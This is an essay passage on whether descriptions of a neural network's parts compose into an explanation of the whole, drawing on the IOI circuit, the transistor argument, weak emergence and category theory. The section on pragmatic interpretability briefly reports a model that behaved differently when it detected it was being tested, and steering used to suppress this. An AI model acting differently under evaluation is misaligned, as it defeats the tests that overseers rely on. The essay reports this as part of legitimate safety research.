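# Obstructions to Compositionality in Neural Networks

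## What it means to understand a network through its parts

A neural network is a long calculation that depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, but nobody designs the steps that produce those outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover these steps after training. They usually do this by reverse engineering, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides into decomposition (breaking the network into simpler parts), description (forming hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact) and validation (testing the hypotheses). They hope that enough good descriptions of the parts will add up to an account of the whole network.

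Whether descriptions of a network's parts add up to a description of the whole is a question of compositionality. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) use a definition commonly credited to the logician Gottlob Frege, that the meaning of a whole follows from the meanings of its parts and the way the parts fit together. An obstruction to compositionality is a specific fact about the whole that the combined descriptions miss, or an ambiguity that they leave open. A computer can calculate the network's output from its weights and input, but it is uncertain whether a person who has only the descriptions could derive what the network does. Gauderis and colleagues warn that if the parts are badly chosen, the work on each of them can be "locally correct while remaining globally uninformative".

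### Layers, heads and the residual stream

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture of today's large language models. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, which it updates through a series of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still often study, has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads followed by a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between tokens by selecting positions in the text so far, reading from their vectors and writing a result at the current position. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers at a single position and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it.

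Heads and MLPs add to the vector instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have written. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the stream $x_i$ that enters layer $i$ becomes

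$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i) + m_i\Big(x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i)\Big),$$

where $h_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th head of the layer and $m_i$ its MLP. After the last layer the model converts the stream into one logit per token of its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score, and a higher logit means a more probable next token.

A transformer is harder to explain part by part than this formula suggests. The final stream is a sum with one term per head and per MLP, and Elhage and colleagues rightly describe the heads of a layer as independent and additive, since they run in parallel and none receives another's output. But the functions that produce these terms are nested across layers. A head in layer nine reads a stream that all the earlier layers have written to, so changing a head in layer three also changes the term from layer nine.

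It is also not obvious that heads, neurons or layers are the right parts. They are the units the architecture provides, and Sharkey and colleagues call splitting a network along these lines the naive approach, because single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things and some representations seem to span layers. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Heads are still used here as a first example, because the best-known explanation of a language model's behaviour consists of heads.

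### The indirect object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The researchers scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences generated from templates, the difference averaged 3.56, or odds of roughly 35 to 1, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

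A model can solve the task by collecting the names in the sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit that carries out this procedure, meaning a subset of the model's parts and connections responsible for the behaviour. They found 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where they turn the attention of the name mover heads away from "John". The three name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Previous token heads and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repetition, and two negative name mover heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to limit confident mistakes. The seventh class, the backup name mover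 heads, was a surprise and needs some explanation of method first.

Wang and colleagues tested their labels as well as inspecting the heads. To check that name movers copy names in general, they multiplied the vector of each name token by each head's weight matrices, as though the head were attending perfectly to that name. They then counted how often the same name was among the top five output tokens. This happened in over 95% of cases for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

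Researchers still use the task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives two reasons. The right answer is a single token, so success is easy to score, and the templates vary along controlled dimensions. The circuit is good evidence about what can go wrong when people explain a network by its parts. But GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, so the circuit is much weaker evidence about how often this happens in the models people now use.

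### Removing parts and swapping their contents

Ablation means removing a part's contribution and observing what changes. The crudest version sets the part's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts may rely on the usual average as a kind of constant offset. Wang and colleagues therefore used mean ablation. They replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as that the head is outputting some name, and erases what varies, such as which name.

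Activation patching is more selective. An activation is the value that a part takes on a particular input, and patching replaces it with the value from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one chosen activation with the saved one, and checks whether the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every part of interest shows where the model handles the landmark. It does not reveal the parts that handle what the two prompts share, such as being English sentences about a location. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead show where the model handles language.

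The direction of the swap matters as well. In denoising, the experimenter copies activations from a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one to learn which parts suffice to restore the behaviour. In noising, the experimenter copies corrupted activations into a clean run to learn which parts are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show the difference. If the output needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does not restore it, because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect, because the other is still intact. In this second case, an experimenter who only noises one part at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters.

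Something similar happened with the name movers. Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once to make sure that they had not missed any copies, and expected the behaviour to collapse. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed little before had taken over the copying, and Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest of these the backup name mover heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement and found a drop of 0.28 from a margin of 2.57, about 11%. They also found that removing both groups together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The starting margins differ, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but both are far smaller than the name movers' role would suggest. It is unclear why the backups exist, though Wang and colleagues guess that the cause is dropout, a training technique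 that disables random units and so encourages redundancy.

The backups also make the circuit as a whole harder to judge. With everything outside the 26 heads ablated except the MLPs, the circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference, which measures faithfulness only to the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues added a stricter test, completeness, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The two did behave alike when the heads were chosen at random. But when the researchers searched for sets of heads that would make them differ, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. So the circuit describes the intact model well on these sentences, but it doesn't reliably show what the model does when parts of it are missing, and for some interventions it describes this poorly.

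### What makes a property compositional

Reich (2016), in *Composition, Cooperation, and Coordination of Computational Systems*, gives a definition exact enough to test. Let $\mathrm{comp}$ be an operation that joins systems $S_1, \dots, S_n$ into one, and let $P$ be a property that assigns a value to each system. The property is compositional if there is some function $g$ such that

$$P\big(\mathrm{comp}(S_1, \dots, S_n)\big) = g\big(P(S_1), \dots, P(S_n)\big).$$

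The function $g$ may depend only on the parts' values and how the parts are joined. Mass meets this condition, with addition as $g$, because a two-kilogram object and a three-kilogram object have a combined mass of five kilograms, whatever they are made of.

Reich's counterexample is the resonance frequency of an electrical circuit made of a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor. None of these parts has a resonance frequency, so there are no values to put into $g$. The circuit's resonance frequency still follows from other properties of the parts. In a series circuit, the angular resonance frequency is $\omega = 1/\sqrt{LC}$, where $L$ is the inductor's inductance and $C$ is the capacitor's capacitance.

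One might think that the trouble is only that the parts lack the property. A slightly larger example shows otherwise. Take two such circuits, with resonance frequencies $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ and inductances $L_1$ and $L_2$, and connect them in a single loop, far enough apart that their magnetic fields do not interact. Inductances in series add, as do the reciprocals of capacitances, and so

$$\omega^2 = \frac{L_1\omega_1^2 + L_2\omega_2^2}{L_1 + L_2}.$$

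Let the frequencies be 1 and 3 in some unit. With equal inductances, the joined circuit resonates at about 2.24. If the slower circuit has three times the inductance of the faster one, the joined circuit resonates at about 1.73. The parts' frequencies and the wiring are the same in both cases, but the joined circuits resonate at different frequencies, so no function $g$ of the parts' frequencies alone can exist. The general way to prove that a property is not compositional is to find two assemblies whose corresponding parts have the same values of the property but whose wholes have different values.

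In this example, if we record each circuit's inductance along with its frequency, we can compute both for the joined circuit. The pair is compositional, although frequency alone is not. Whether descriptions of parts compose therefore depends largely on what they record.

The same holds for networks. If each head is described by its complete mathematical function, composition succeeds trivially, because the function of the whole network follows by substitution, but the description is as unreadable as the weights. If each head is described only by how much removing it damages the output, composition fails. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup head and an irrelevant head can look identical in the intact model, where removing either one does no damage. After the primary head is removed, however, removing the backup changes the output, while removing the irrelevant head does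 not. Interpretability researchers want descriptions between these extremes, such as "copies the name it attends to", and no general theorem establishes whether such descriptions compose.

The existence of $g$ is also a weak requirement. Reich distinguishes properties for which some algorithm computes $g$ from those for which $g$ exists mathematically but no algorithm computes it. Even when an algorithm exists, it may take far too long to run.

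### Two directions, and two meanings of "local"

In *Obstructions to Compositionality*, a paper in category theory (the branch of mathematics that studies structure through composable maps), Puca, Hadzihasanovic and colleagues (2023) distinguish composition from decomposition. Composition, the direction discussed so far, derives facts about the whole from facts about its parts, and decomposition does the reverse. They call a property fully compositional when both are possible and each undoes the other, but they note that more often only one direction works.

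The masses of the parts determine the mass of the whole, but a total of five kilograms leaves open how the parts share it. *Minimalistic System Modelling* (Galmiche, Lang and Pym, 2024) provides an opposite case with a model of distributed computer systems. It starts from the principle that the global behaviour of a system shows up in the behaviour of each component. If a system reads, writes, writes again and reads again, then the component that handles input has a record of two reads, and one that handled output would have a record of two writes. The full history determines both records, but two reads and two writes can interleave in six ways, so the history cannot be recovered from the records.

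Interpretability needs both decomposition and composition, and the evidence for each is different. Wang and colleagues found their circuit mostly by decomposition. They began at the logits, looked for the heads that affected them directly, then for the heads that affected those, and so on back towards the input. Running the circuit by itself is in a sense a test of composition, but it uses the 26 actual heads with all their weights. The 87% result shows that these heads nearly suffice for the behaviour, but not that the descriptions of them suffice. Testing the descriptions would require replacing each head with something that does only what its description states, and then running the result.

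Gauderis and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's intermediate activations. Discarding the repeated name would give the right answer on every IOI sentence even if GPT-2 small did something quite different internally, which is why the experiments on individual heads were necessary.

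The word "local" has two senses here, which causes confusion. Galmiche and colleagues use it for the behaviour of one component. In work on explaining individual decisions, a local method explains one output on one input, often by marking the input words that mattered, and may treat the network as a single block. Gauderis and colleagues use the word both ways within a few pages. The two senses are independent. A statement about what one name mover does on the Mary sentence is local to both a part and an input. "This head copies names, in any text" is local only to a part. The IOI circuit is not local to a part, because it joins many parts, but it covers only sentences of a certain form.

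Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result supports claims only about the prompts used to produce it. One experiment by Wang and colleagues partly shows how much this restriction matters. Since the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, they went beyond their original templates by adding a sentence that repeats the other name as well. For example, they put "Mary had a good day" between the sentence that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives away a bottle of milk. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences, and the average logit difference fell to 1.23. A control sentence that repeated "John" instead did not hurt performance. The researchers had thus used their account of the circuit to correctly predict a failure on inputs it was not built from. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second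 "Mary", a pattern absent from the original data, and the researchers did not claim to understand the mechanism on the new sentences.

### Modularity and compositional generalisation

Modularity, which concerns whether a network has separable parts, is distinct from compositionality, though the two often go by similar names. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) distinguishes structural modularity, in which units connect more densely within clusters than between them, from functional modularity, in which components are somewhat independent and specialised in what they do. Neither kind of modularity amounts to a compositional explanation of the network.

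In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) test for functional modularity using double dissociation, a criterion from neuroscience. It is met when damage to one region impairs task A but spares task B, and damage to another region does the reverse. They trained small recurrent networks (which process a sequence step by step) on eleven cognitive tasks, then compared two of the tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with one common type of neuron, they found no division of the neurons into two groups that separated these tasks well. Their index of dissociation was 0.00 when they grouped neurons by how much each one's activity varied with each task, and 0.08 for the best regrouping they could find. When they allowed the parts to be directions in the space of all neurons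 together, the index rose to 0.47, so the networks were partly modular, but only when divided into suitable parts.

An experimenter can now disable one task and leave the other largely intact, but how the network reverses a direction remains unexplained. Conversely, a stack of purely linear layers may have no modules, because every layer serves every task, but multiplying the layers' matrices still gives the exact behaviour of the whole network.

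Compositional generalisation is a model's ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements. The classic test is SCAN, a set of simple commands introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017). A network learns "jump" only as a single-word command, along with many other commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice", and must then carry out "jump twice". The recurrent networks of the time failed at this, even though they scored 99.8% on new commands when the training and test sets were split at random.

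Later training methods scored much higher on such benchmarks, but a high score doesn't show how a network produces its answers. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) examined a small transformer trained on many invented miniature languages to learn the rules of a new one from a few examples. It answered 95.2% of new queries correctly. However, it could answer both halves of a two-rule chain correctly and still fail on the whole chain. Its accuracy also fell from 98.4% to 64.5% as inputs grew from two tokens to eight, although these lengths were all within its training range. Willkomm and colleagues add that even passing every behavioural test would not establish that the mechanism is compositional. Establishing that would require recovering an explicit grammar from the network's internal computations,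 which is more than finding circuits for individual tasks. Conversely, a network that people understood completely might still get "jump twice" wrong, and a good explanation of its parts would then have to predict the error.

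## Why known parts and known connections can leave the whole unexplained

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope that descriptions of the parts will add up to a description of the whole, an approach that *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) calls bottom-up. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that understanding the parts and their connections does not guarantee understanding the whole.

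### The transistor argument

Wentworth understands transistors well enough for digital circuitry. A transistor is a switch in which a high voltage on one terminal, the gate, lets current flow between two others, and a low voltage stops it. He also knows how to wire transistors into a processor and memory, write machine code and a compiler for a language such as Python, and write a Python program that trains and runs a neural network. Although he knows all the pieces and how they connect, he doesn't really understand what goes on inside the trained network. He concludes that interpretability is not composable, meaning that if you take things you can interpret and connect them in a way you understand, you do not necessarily get a system you can interpret.

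Wentworth claims that interpretable pieces do not "necessarily" make an interpretable whole. One counterexample is enough to establish this, but he has not shown that such pieces never do.

The premise that a single transistor acts as a switch is sound. A real transistor is an analogue device with much physics that this description omits, but chip designers keep the voltages in a range where the omitted physics hardly matters. The description is therefore true partly because of how designers use transistors.

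The premise about the connections is easier to dispute. Someone can know the chip, the compiler and the training program without knowing the weights, which training produced and the chip only stores. One could say that the weights are a piece Wentworth doesn't understand, so he was not joining only understood pieces. Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. On that comparison, the hardware version of the argument establishes only the uncontroversial point that you can know a computer without knowing the programs on it.

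But the argument still holds for the parts inside the network. Each neuron's calculation is simple, and the weights show which neuron feeds which. Anyone can download GPT-2 small and look up every weight. Explaining how the model chooses "Mary" over "John" still takes a great deal of further work, like that of Wang and colleagues.

The final premise is that nobody understands the trained network. This is still broadly true, although researchers have explained some circuits in some models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. However, the premise concerns only the present, and perhaps nobody understands the network because nobody has done enough work yet. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that explaining the whole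 takes work beyond explaining the parts, but it does not establish that this work must fail.

Even the modest conclusion has practical consequences. Nobody claims that an AI system is interpretable because transistors are, but Wentworth notes that people do talk about hiring ten thousand researchers to interpret one little circuit each. He thinks this leaves out the central problem of combining the ten thousand explanations into one, which gets harder as the number of pieces grows. Ten thousand circuits form almost 50 million pairs, and in principle any pair might interact. Wentworth similarly argues that, for oversight, confirming that no logic gate does anything suspicious while a program runs would do approximately nothing to stop the program from behaving maliciously.

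### Determined by the parts, but not understood from them

The transistors and the stored weights fix everything the network does, so none of this means that it contains something over and above its parts. The philosopher Mark Bedau's notion of weak emergence fits such cases. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) considers a system of small parts with a rule for how the parts' states change over time. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions "but only by simulation". In a closed, deterministic system, the only external condition is the starting state, and simulating means applying the rule repeatedly and looking at the result.

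Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive one step earlier, and a living cell survives if two or three were. A short derivation from this rule shows that a two-by-two block of living cells never changes. Each of the four has three living neighbours and so survives, and no dead cell beside the block has more than two, so none comes alive. But the R pentomino, five living cells shaped roughly like the letter R, throws off debris and moving patterns, and there is no obvious way to tell from the rule whether it will grow for ever. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run it, which shows that it stops growing after 1,103 steps.

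In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002), Bedau calls the first kind of reasoning a short-cut derivation and adds that properties allow short cuts to different degrees. Where no short cut exists, even an imaginary calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through every step. He also observes that the parts of such systems are sensitive to context, so knowing how a part behaves alone or in a simple setting does not tell you how it will behave in a complicated one.

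Parts and whole can be related in three different ways. The parts may determine a fact about the whole, someone may be able to derive that fact from the parts, and someone may understand why it holds. Bedau points out that a derivation by simulation can be too detailed and unstructured for anyone to grasp. If you run GPT-2 small on the Mary sentence, you derive its answer from its parts in full detail but learn almost nothing about why it gives that answer.

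*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) tentatively suggests that the abilities of neural networks are weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because the only way to find out which abilities a model will acquire from a dataset is to make them occur. This is a claim about training, and whether a trained network's behavior is weakly emergent is a separate question. Running the network on a single input takes a fixed number of steps and shows what the network does with that input. Checking a claim about all inputs by simulation would mean running every one of them, and how much computing the alternatives need is a question for complexity theory. Proving that any property of a network is weakly emergent is also hard, because the definition requires that no short cut exists, not just that nobody has found one. Some parts of some networks do have short cuts, as the curve detectors described below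 illustrate.

*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the philosopher Wilson's objection that weak emergence concerns only what people can know, not how the system is. Bedau means weak emergence as a fact about which derivations exist. The difference matters little for interpretability, because explanations are for people, and a derivation that nobody can follow is no use as an explanation on either reading.

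### Wrong level, or missing interfaces

Perhaps transistors are the wrong level. The same network can run on another chip with a different layout, so most facts about the transistors can't matter to how it completes a sentence. Bedau's definition allows for this reply, because a property can be weakly emergent relative to one choice of small parts and not relative to another. The reply is correct about transistors, but we still have to find the right level inside the network.

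A better reply is that people join interpretable pieces into interpretable systems all the time. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code and a semiconductor factory has a vast number of components, yet people run and repair both. They can do this because of interfaces, which are agreed ways to use a part without knowing its insides. A programmer who calls a sorting function needs to know that it returns a sorted list, but not how it sorts. If the interfaces are good and unplanned interactions are few, hardly any of the 50 million pairs need attention. Herbert Simon called systems whose parts interact only weakly across such boundaries "nearly decomposable".

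This reply has limits even for engineered systems. *On compositionality*, a discussion of an essay by the theorist Jules Hedges, quotes his view that compositionality is "extremely delicate" and worth going to extreme lengths to achieve. It adds that real interfaces leak, which blurs the line he draws between compositional and emergent systems. The people who run a large software project or an army usually have a good overview of it, but that doesn't guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

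Neural networks pose a further difficulty because nobody designed the interfaces between their parts. *Updates on 2023/1/11* (2023), a note on engineering with deep learning, describes a tension between composability and performance. Deep learning systems generally perform best when engineers train them end to end, but then the intermediate features are not meant for human use, and people cannot reason about the whole as reliably as they can about ordinary software. In a transformer, all the circuits share one residual stream, so nothing in the architecture keeps them apart. Clean interfaces might still form during training, but researchers have to establish that case by case.

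### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested something close to Wentworth's situation. They studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that powered the Apple I. A nearly identical chip ran Atari's early games console. Another team had photographed the 6502 and reconstructed its 3,510 switching transistors and their connections accurately enough for a simulated copy to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours of an animal, and applied standard neuroscience methods to find out how the chip produced them.

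A chip is useful here because engineers already know how it works. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes its internal state, for example by having an arithmetic unit add the contents of two registers (small stores that each hold one number). The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders are made of logic gates, and the gates are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped for an account of this kind.

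Jonas and Kording first lesioned the chip by forcing one transistor at a time permanently on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Lesioning made no difference for 1,565 transistors. It stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200, and only one game for 186. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of these are Donkey Kong transistors, because the transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, and the ones that matter for one game may well matter for another that nobody tried.

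The other methods recovered fragments of how the chip works. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their wiring found groups with real roles, such as those that hold the chip's state and those that mostly act as inverters. When Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components, some tracked the chip's clock and one tracked the signal for reading or writing memory. Several transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of the five they examined was directly related to that brightness. They also used Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict the future activity of another. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. In Donkey Kong it reported communication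 between two parts of the decoder, although they decode independently.

Jonas and Kording found that treating transistors as independent badly mispredicted how many in a sample of 64 would switch at the same time. Little in the pairwise correlations indicated this, because most were very weak, which suggested that the transistors could be treated as independent.

None of the methods revealed the cycle of fetching and decoding, or the hierarchy from adders down to transistors. *neuroscience needs behavior* concludes that interventionist neuroscience could not explain how the processor worked. That seems a little strong, because the lesions were the study's only intervention, and a crude one. The other methods analyzed wiring or recordings. Jonas and Kording blame current approaches rather than the chip. They think they would have done better if they could have controlled exactly which code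 the chip was running, or had known that it contained adders and looked for them, or had used methods that search for hierarchy.

### What carries over to neural networks

Interpretability researchers often point out that their work is easier than neuroscientists' work. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages. Interpretability researchers can record every neuron on as many inputs as they like, they have all the weights, they can remove a neuron or set it to any value, and they can all work on exactly the same network. Kästner and Crook give similar reasons in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* when responding to the objection that decades of neuroscience have not explained the brain.

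These are real advantages, but Jonas and Kording had most of them too. They knew the complete wiring and how each transistor responds, and they could record from all the transistors and disable any of them exactly. Perfect access was not enough by itself. A researcher who ablates one head at a time on three tasks could find the equivalent of a Donkey Kong transistor just as easily.

Researchers now choose better experiments. Jonas and Kording wanted to control the code their processor ran, and people who study language models can do the equivalent by controlling the text, as Wang and colleagues did when they changed the names in their sentences but kept the grammar fixed. Activation patching is also much more selective than jamming a transistor, because the patched part keeps working. These experiments come much closer to isolating a single computation.

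In another respect the chip was the easier case, because its designers built it out of modules. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that a module-by-module description of a chip could satisfy an electrical engineer, but nobody knows whether the brain has that kind of hierarchical structure. Nobody knows whether a trained network does either. A trained network comes with no designer's diagram, so researchers can't check their account against the truth the way Jonas and Kording could with the chip.

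### The case for starting from the top

This old worry became an open dispute in 2025. In March, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations using a small number of active features. In April, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay supporting more work on mechanistic interpretability. He recalled that for decades the conventional wisdom had been that models were inscrutable "black boxes". Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott answered in May with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), published in AI Frontiers.

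Hendrycks and Hiscott start from complex systems, in which huge numbers of components influence one another through weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists do not usually explain such systems from the smallest parts upwards. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the air, and few psychologists try to explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Neural networks are also complex systems, so Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the same to hold for them.

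One argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out much of an advanced model's behaviour. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation might run to a kilobyte. If the explanation captured the model's behaviour, someone could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same job. What the explanation leaves out will be the rare cases, which account for much of the model's complexity and are often where the risks arise.

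Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's track record, calling its returns "roughly nonexistent." In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when the researchers tried another dataset. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, DeepMind researchers spent months on a group of components involved in one task, and these did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Some of the examples on the list are not relevant to composition, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered for one output and do not describe a network's parts. But the BERT and Chinchilla cases are the kind of failure we would expect from the transistor argument, because a description that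 held in one setting did not carry over to another.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, a method Hendrycks has worked on himself. Its basic unit is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and researchers try to detect, strengthen or suppress the patterns that correspond to traits such as honesty. As support, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the finding that models often keep much of their overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. This suggests that single parts matter less than their organisation, but it is weaker evidence that nobody can work that organisation out. Mechanistic researchers also study connections, not only parts.

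Bedau's variations on the Game of Life help to show when the top-down approach should work. If a living cell needs exactly three living neighbours to survive, instead of two or three, every starting pattern soon collapses into a few small stable or blinking ones. Bedau found this law by watching many runs, and it predicts the general outcome without being derived from the behaviour of individual cells. Under the ordinary rule, there is no typical outcome, and changing one cell can alter everything. The comparison with weather assumes that networks resemble the three-neighbour version. Their tolerance for losing layers supports this assumption, but the long tail of rare cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves stress is evidence against it. A pattern of activity that tracks honesty on ordinary inputs could fail on unusual ones, much as the Chinchilla components did.

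### How defenders of mechanistic work reply

Kästner and Crook answer the general objection from complexity. They argue that researchers look for patterns rather than inspecting GPT-3's 175 billion parameters one by one, and that patterns recurring throughout a network reduce its effective complexity. An explanation also doesn't need to describe individual parameters to be useful.

Their main example is a set of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied. The circuit spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. Simple edge filters feed into rough line detectors, which feed into detectors for lines and early curves, and these combine into full curve detectors. The researchers then used this account to set the weights of a new curve-detecting network by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*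 mentions that they also spliced a reimplemented piece into the model.

This comes close to the test that the indirect object circuit lacks. Someone turned the description back into a working part, so the description must have contained most of what mattered. It is also evidence against the argument from compression, since a few sentences covered 50,000 parameters. But it is a favourable case, because the early vision of InceptionV1 has only about 1,000 distinct neurons by Olah's estimate, and detecting curves is a much better-defined task than most of what a language model does.

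Another weakness of the argument from compression is that an explanation can be long and still usable. A student of the 6502 learns about adders, then about the gates inside them, and never has to think about 3,510 transistors at once. Hendrycks and Hiscott are surely right that no paragraph will explain a frontier model, but defenders of mechanistic work don't need one. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because you can't predict from "lines and early curves combine into curves" what the circuit will do with a strange image.

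Kästner and Crook give an example in which knowing the parts did help explain a model's response to a strange image. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made this behaviour easy to explain and predict, even though they had not explained CLIP as a whole.

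That kind of partial success has since become a programme of its own, which Barez and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability, as distinct from ambitious interpretability. Pragmatic researchers work on tasks that stand in for future safety problems and use whatever method does best, including methods that ignore the model's internals. They don't think full understanding is necessary, and so concede much of what Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted. In one such project, researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs that it was being tested. They suppressed this awareness by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. This let them evaluate how the model behaved without the awareness, although they did not fully explain the mechanism.

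Researchers who aim for complete understanding reply that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures or deception. They propose starting with loose measures of how faithful an explanation is and tightening them as methods improve. Leo Gao, who advocates this approach, accepts that current tools fall far short of full coverage. A compromise is to build models whose parts are easier to interpret from the start, which means designing some of the interfaces that ordinary training leaves out. Barez and colleagues are unsure whether this can lead to complete understanding.

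The transistor argument is mainly a problem for the ambitious programme, because only that programme requires descriptions of the parts to combine into an explanation of the whole. A steering vector can be useful even if nobody knows how it connects with the rest of the model, but without that knowledge it offers little assurance about behaviour that nobody thought to test.

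## What is lost when descriptions of parts are joined

The transistor argument is a reason to think that something can go missing between explanations of the parts and an explanation of the whole, but it does not show what. Puca and colleagues, who distinguish composition from decomposition, also give a way to list what is missing. In their method, which uses category theory, a description is a map that assigns a summary to every system. Given two systems, you can summarise each one and then join the summaries, or join the systems and then summarise the whole. If the two results differ, the difference is what the summaries of the parts have lost.

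### Lax, oplax and strong descriptions

Write $P(f)$ for the summary of a system $f$, and $f \mathbin{;} g$ for the system in which $f$ feeds into $g$. The description $P$ is lax if there is always a map from the joined summaries to the summary of the joined system:

$$P(f) \mathbin{;} P(g) \;\to\; P(f \mathbin{;} g).$$

It is oplax if the map runs the other way:

$$P(f \mathbin{;} g) \;\to\; P(f) \mathbin{;} P(g).$$

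It is strong if the map is reversible, so that the two sides carry the same information.

The arrow's meaning depends on the summaries. In several of the examples below, a summary is a list of connections, such as "the input reaches output 3", and the arrow means that every connection on the left also appears on the right. If such a description is lax, the joined summaries contain only true connections but may leave some out, whereas if it is oplax, they contain every true connection but may add false ones. So you can use a lax description to show that a signal can get through a system, and an oplax one to show that it can't.

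### A path that crosses the boundary three times

Puca and colleagues' first example uses open graphs. These are networks of points and links in which some points are inputs and others are outputs, so that one graph's outputs can attach to the next graph's inputs. The summary of an open graph is its reachability relation, which lists the input-output pairs connected by a path.

Suppose the left half, $G$, has one input and three outputs, numbered 1 to 3. It links its input to output 1, and output 2 to output 3. The right half, $H$, has one output and three inputs, which attach to the outputs of $G$ and are numbered to match. It links input 1 to input 2, and input 3 to its output.

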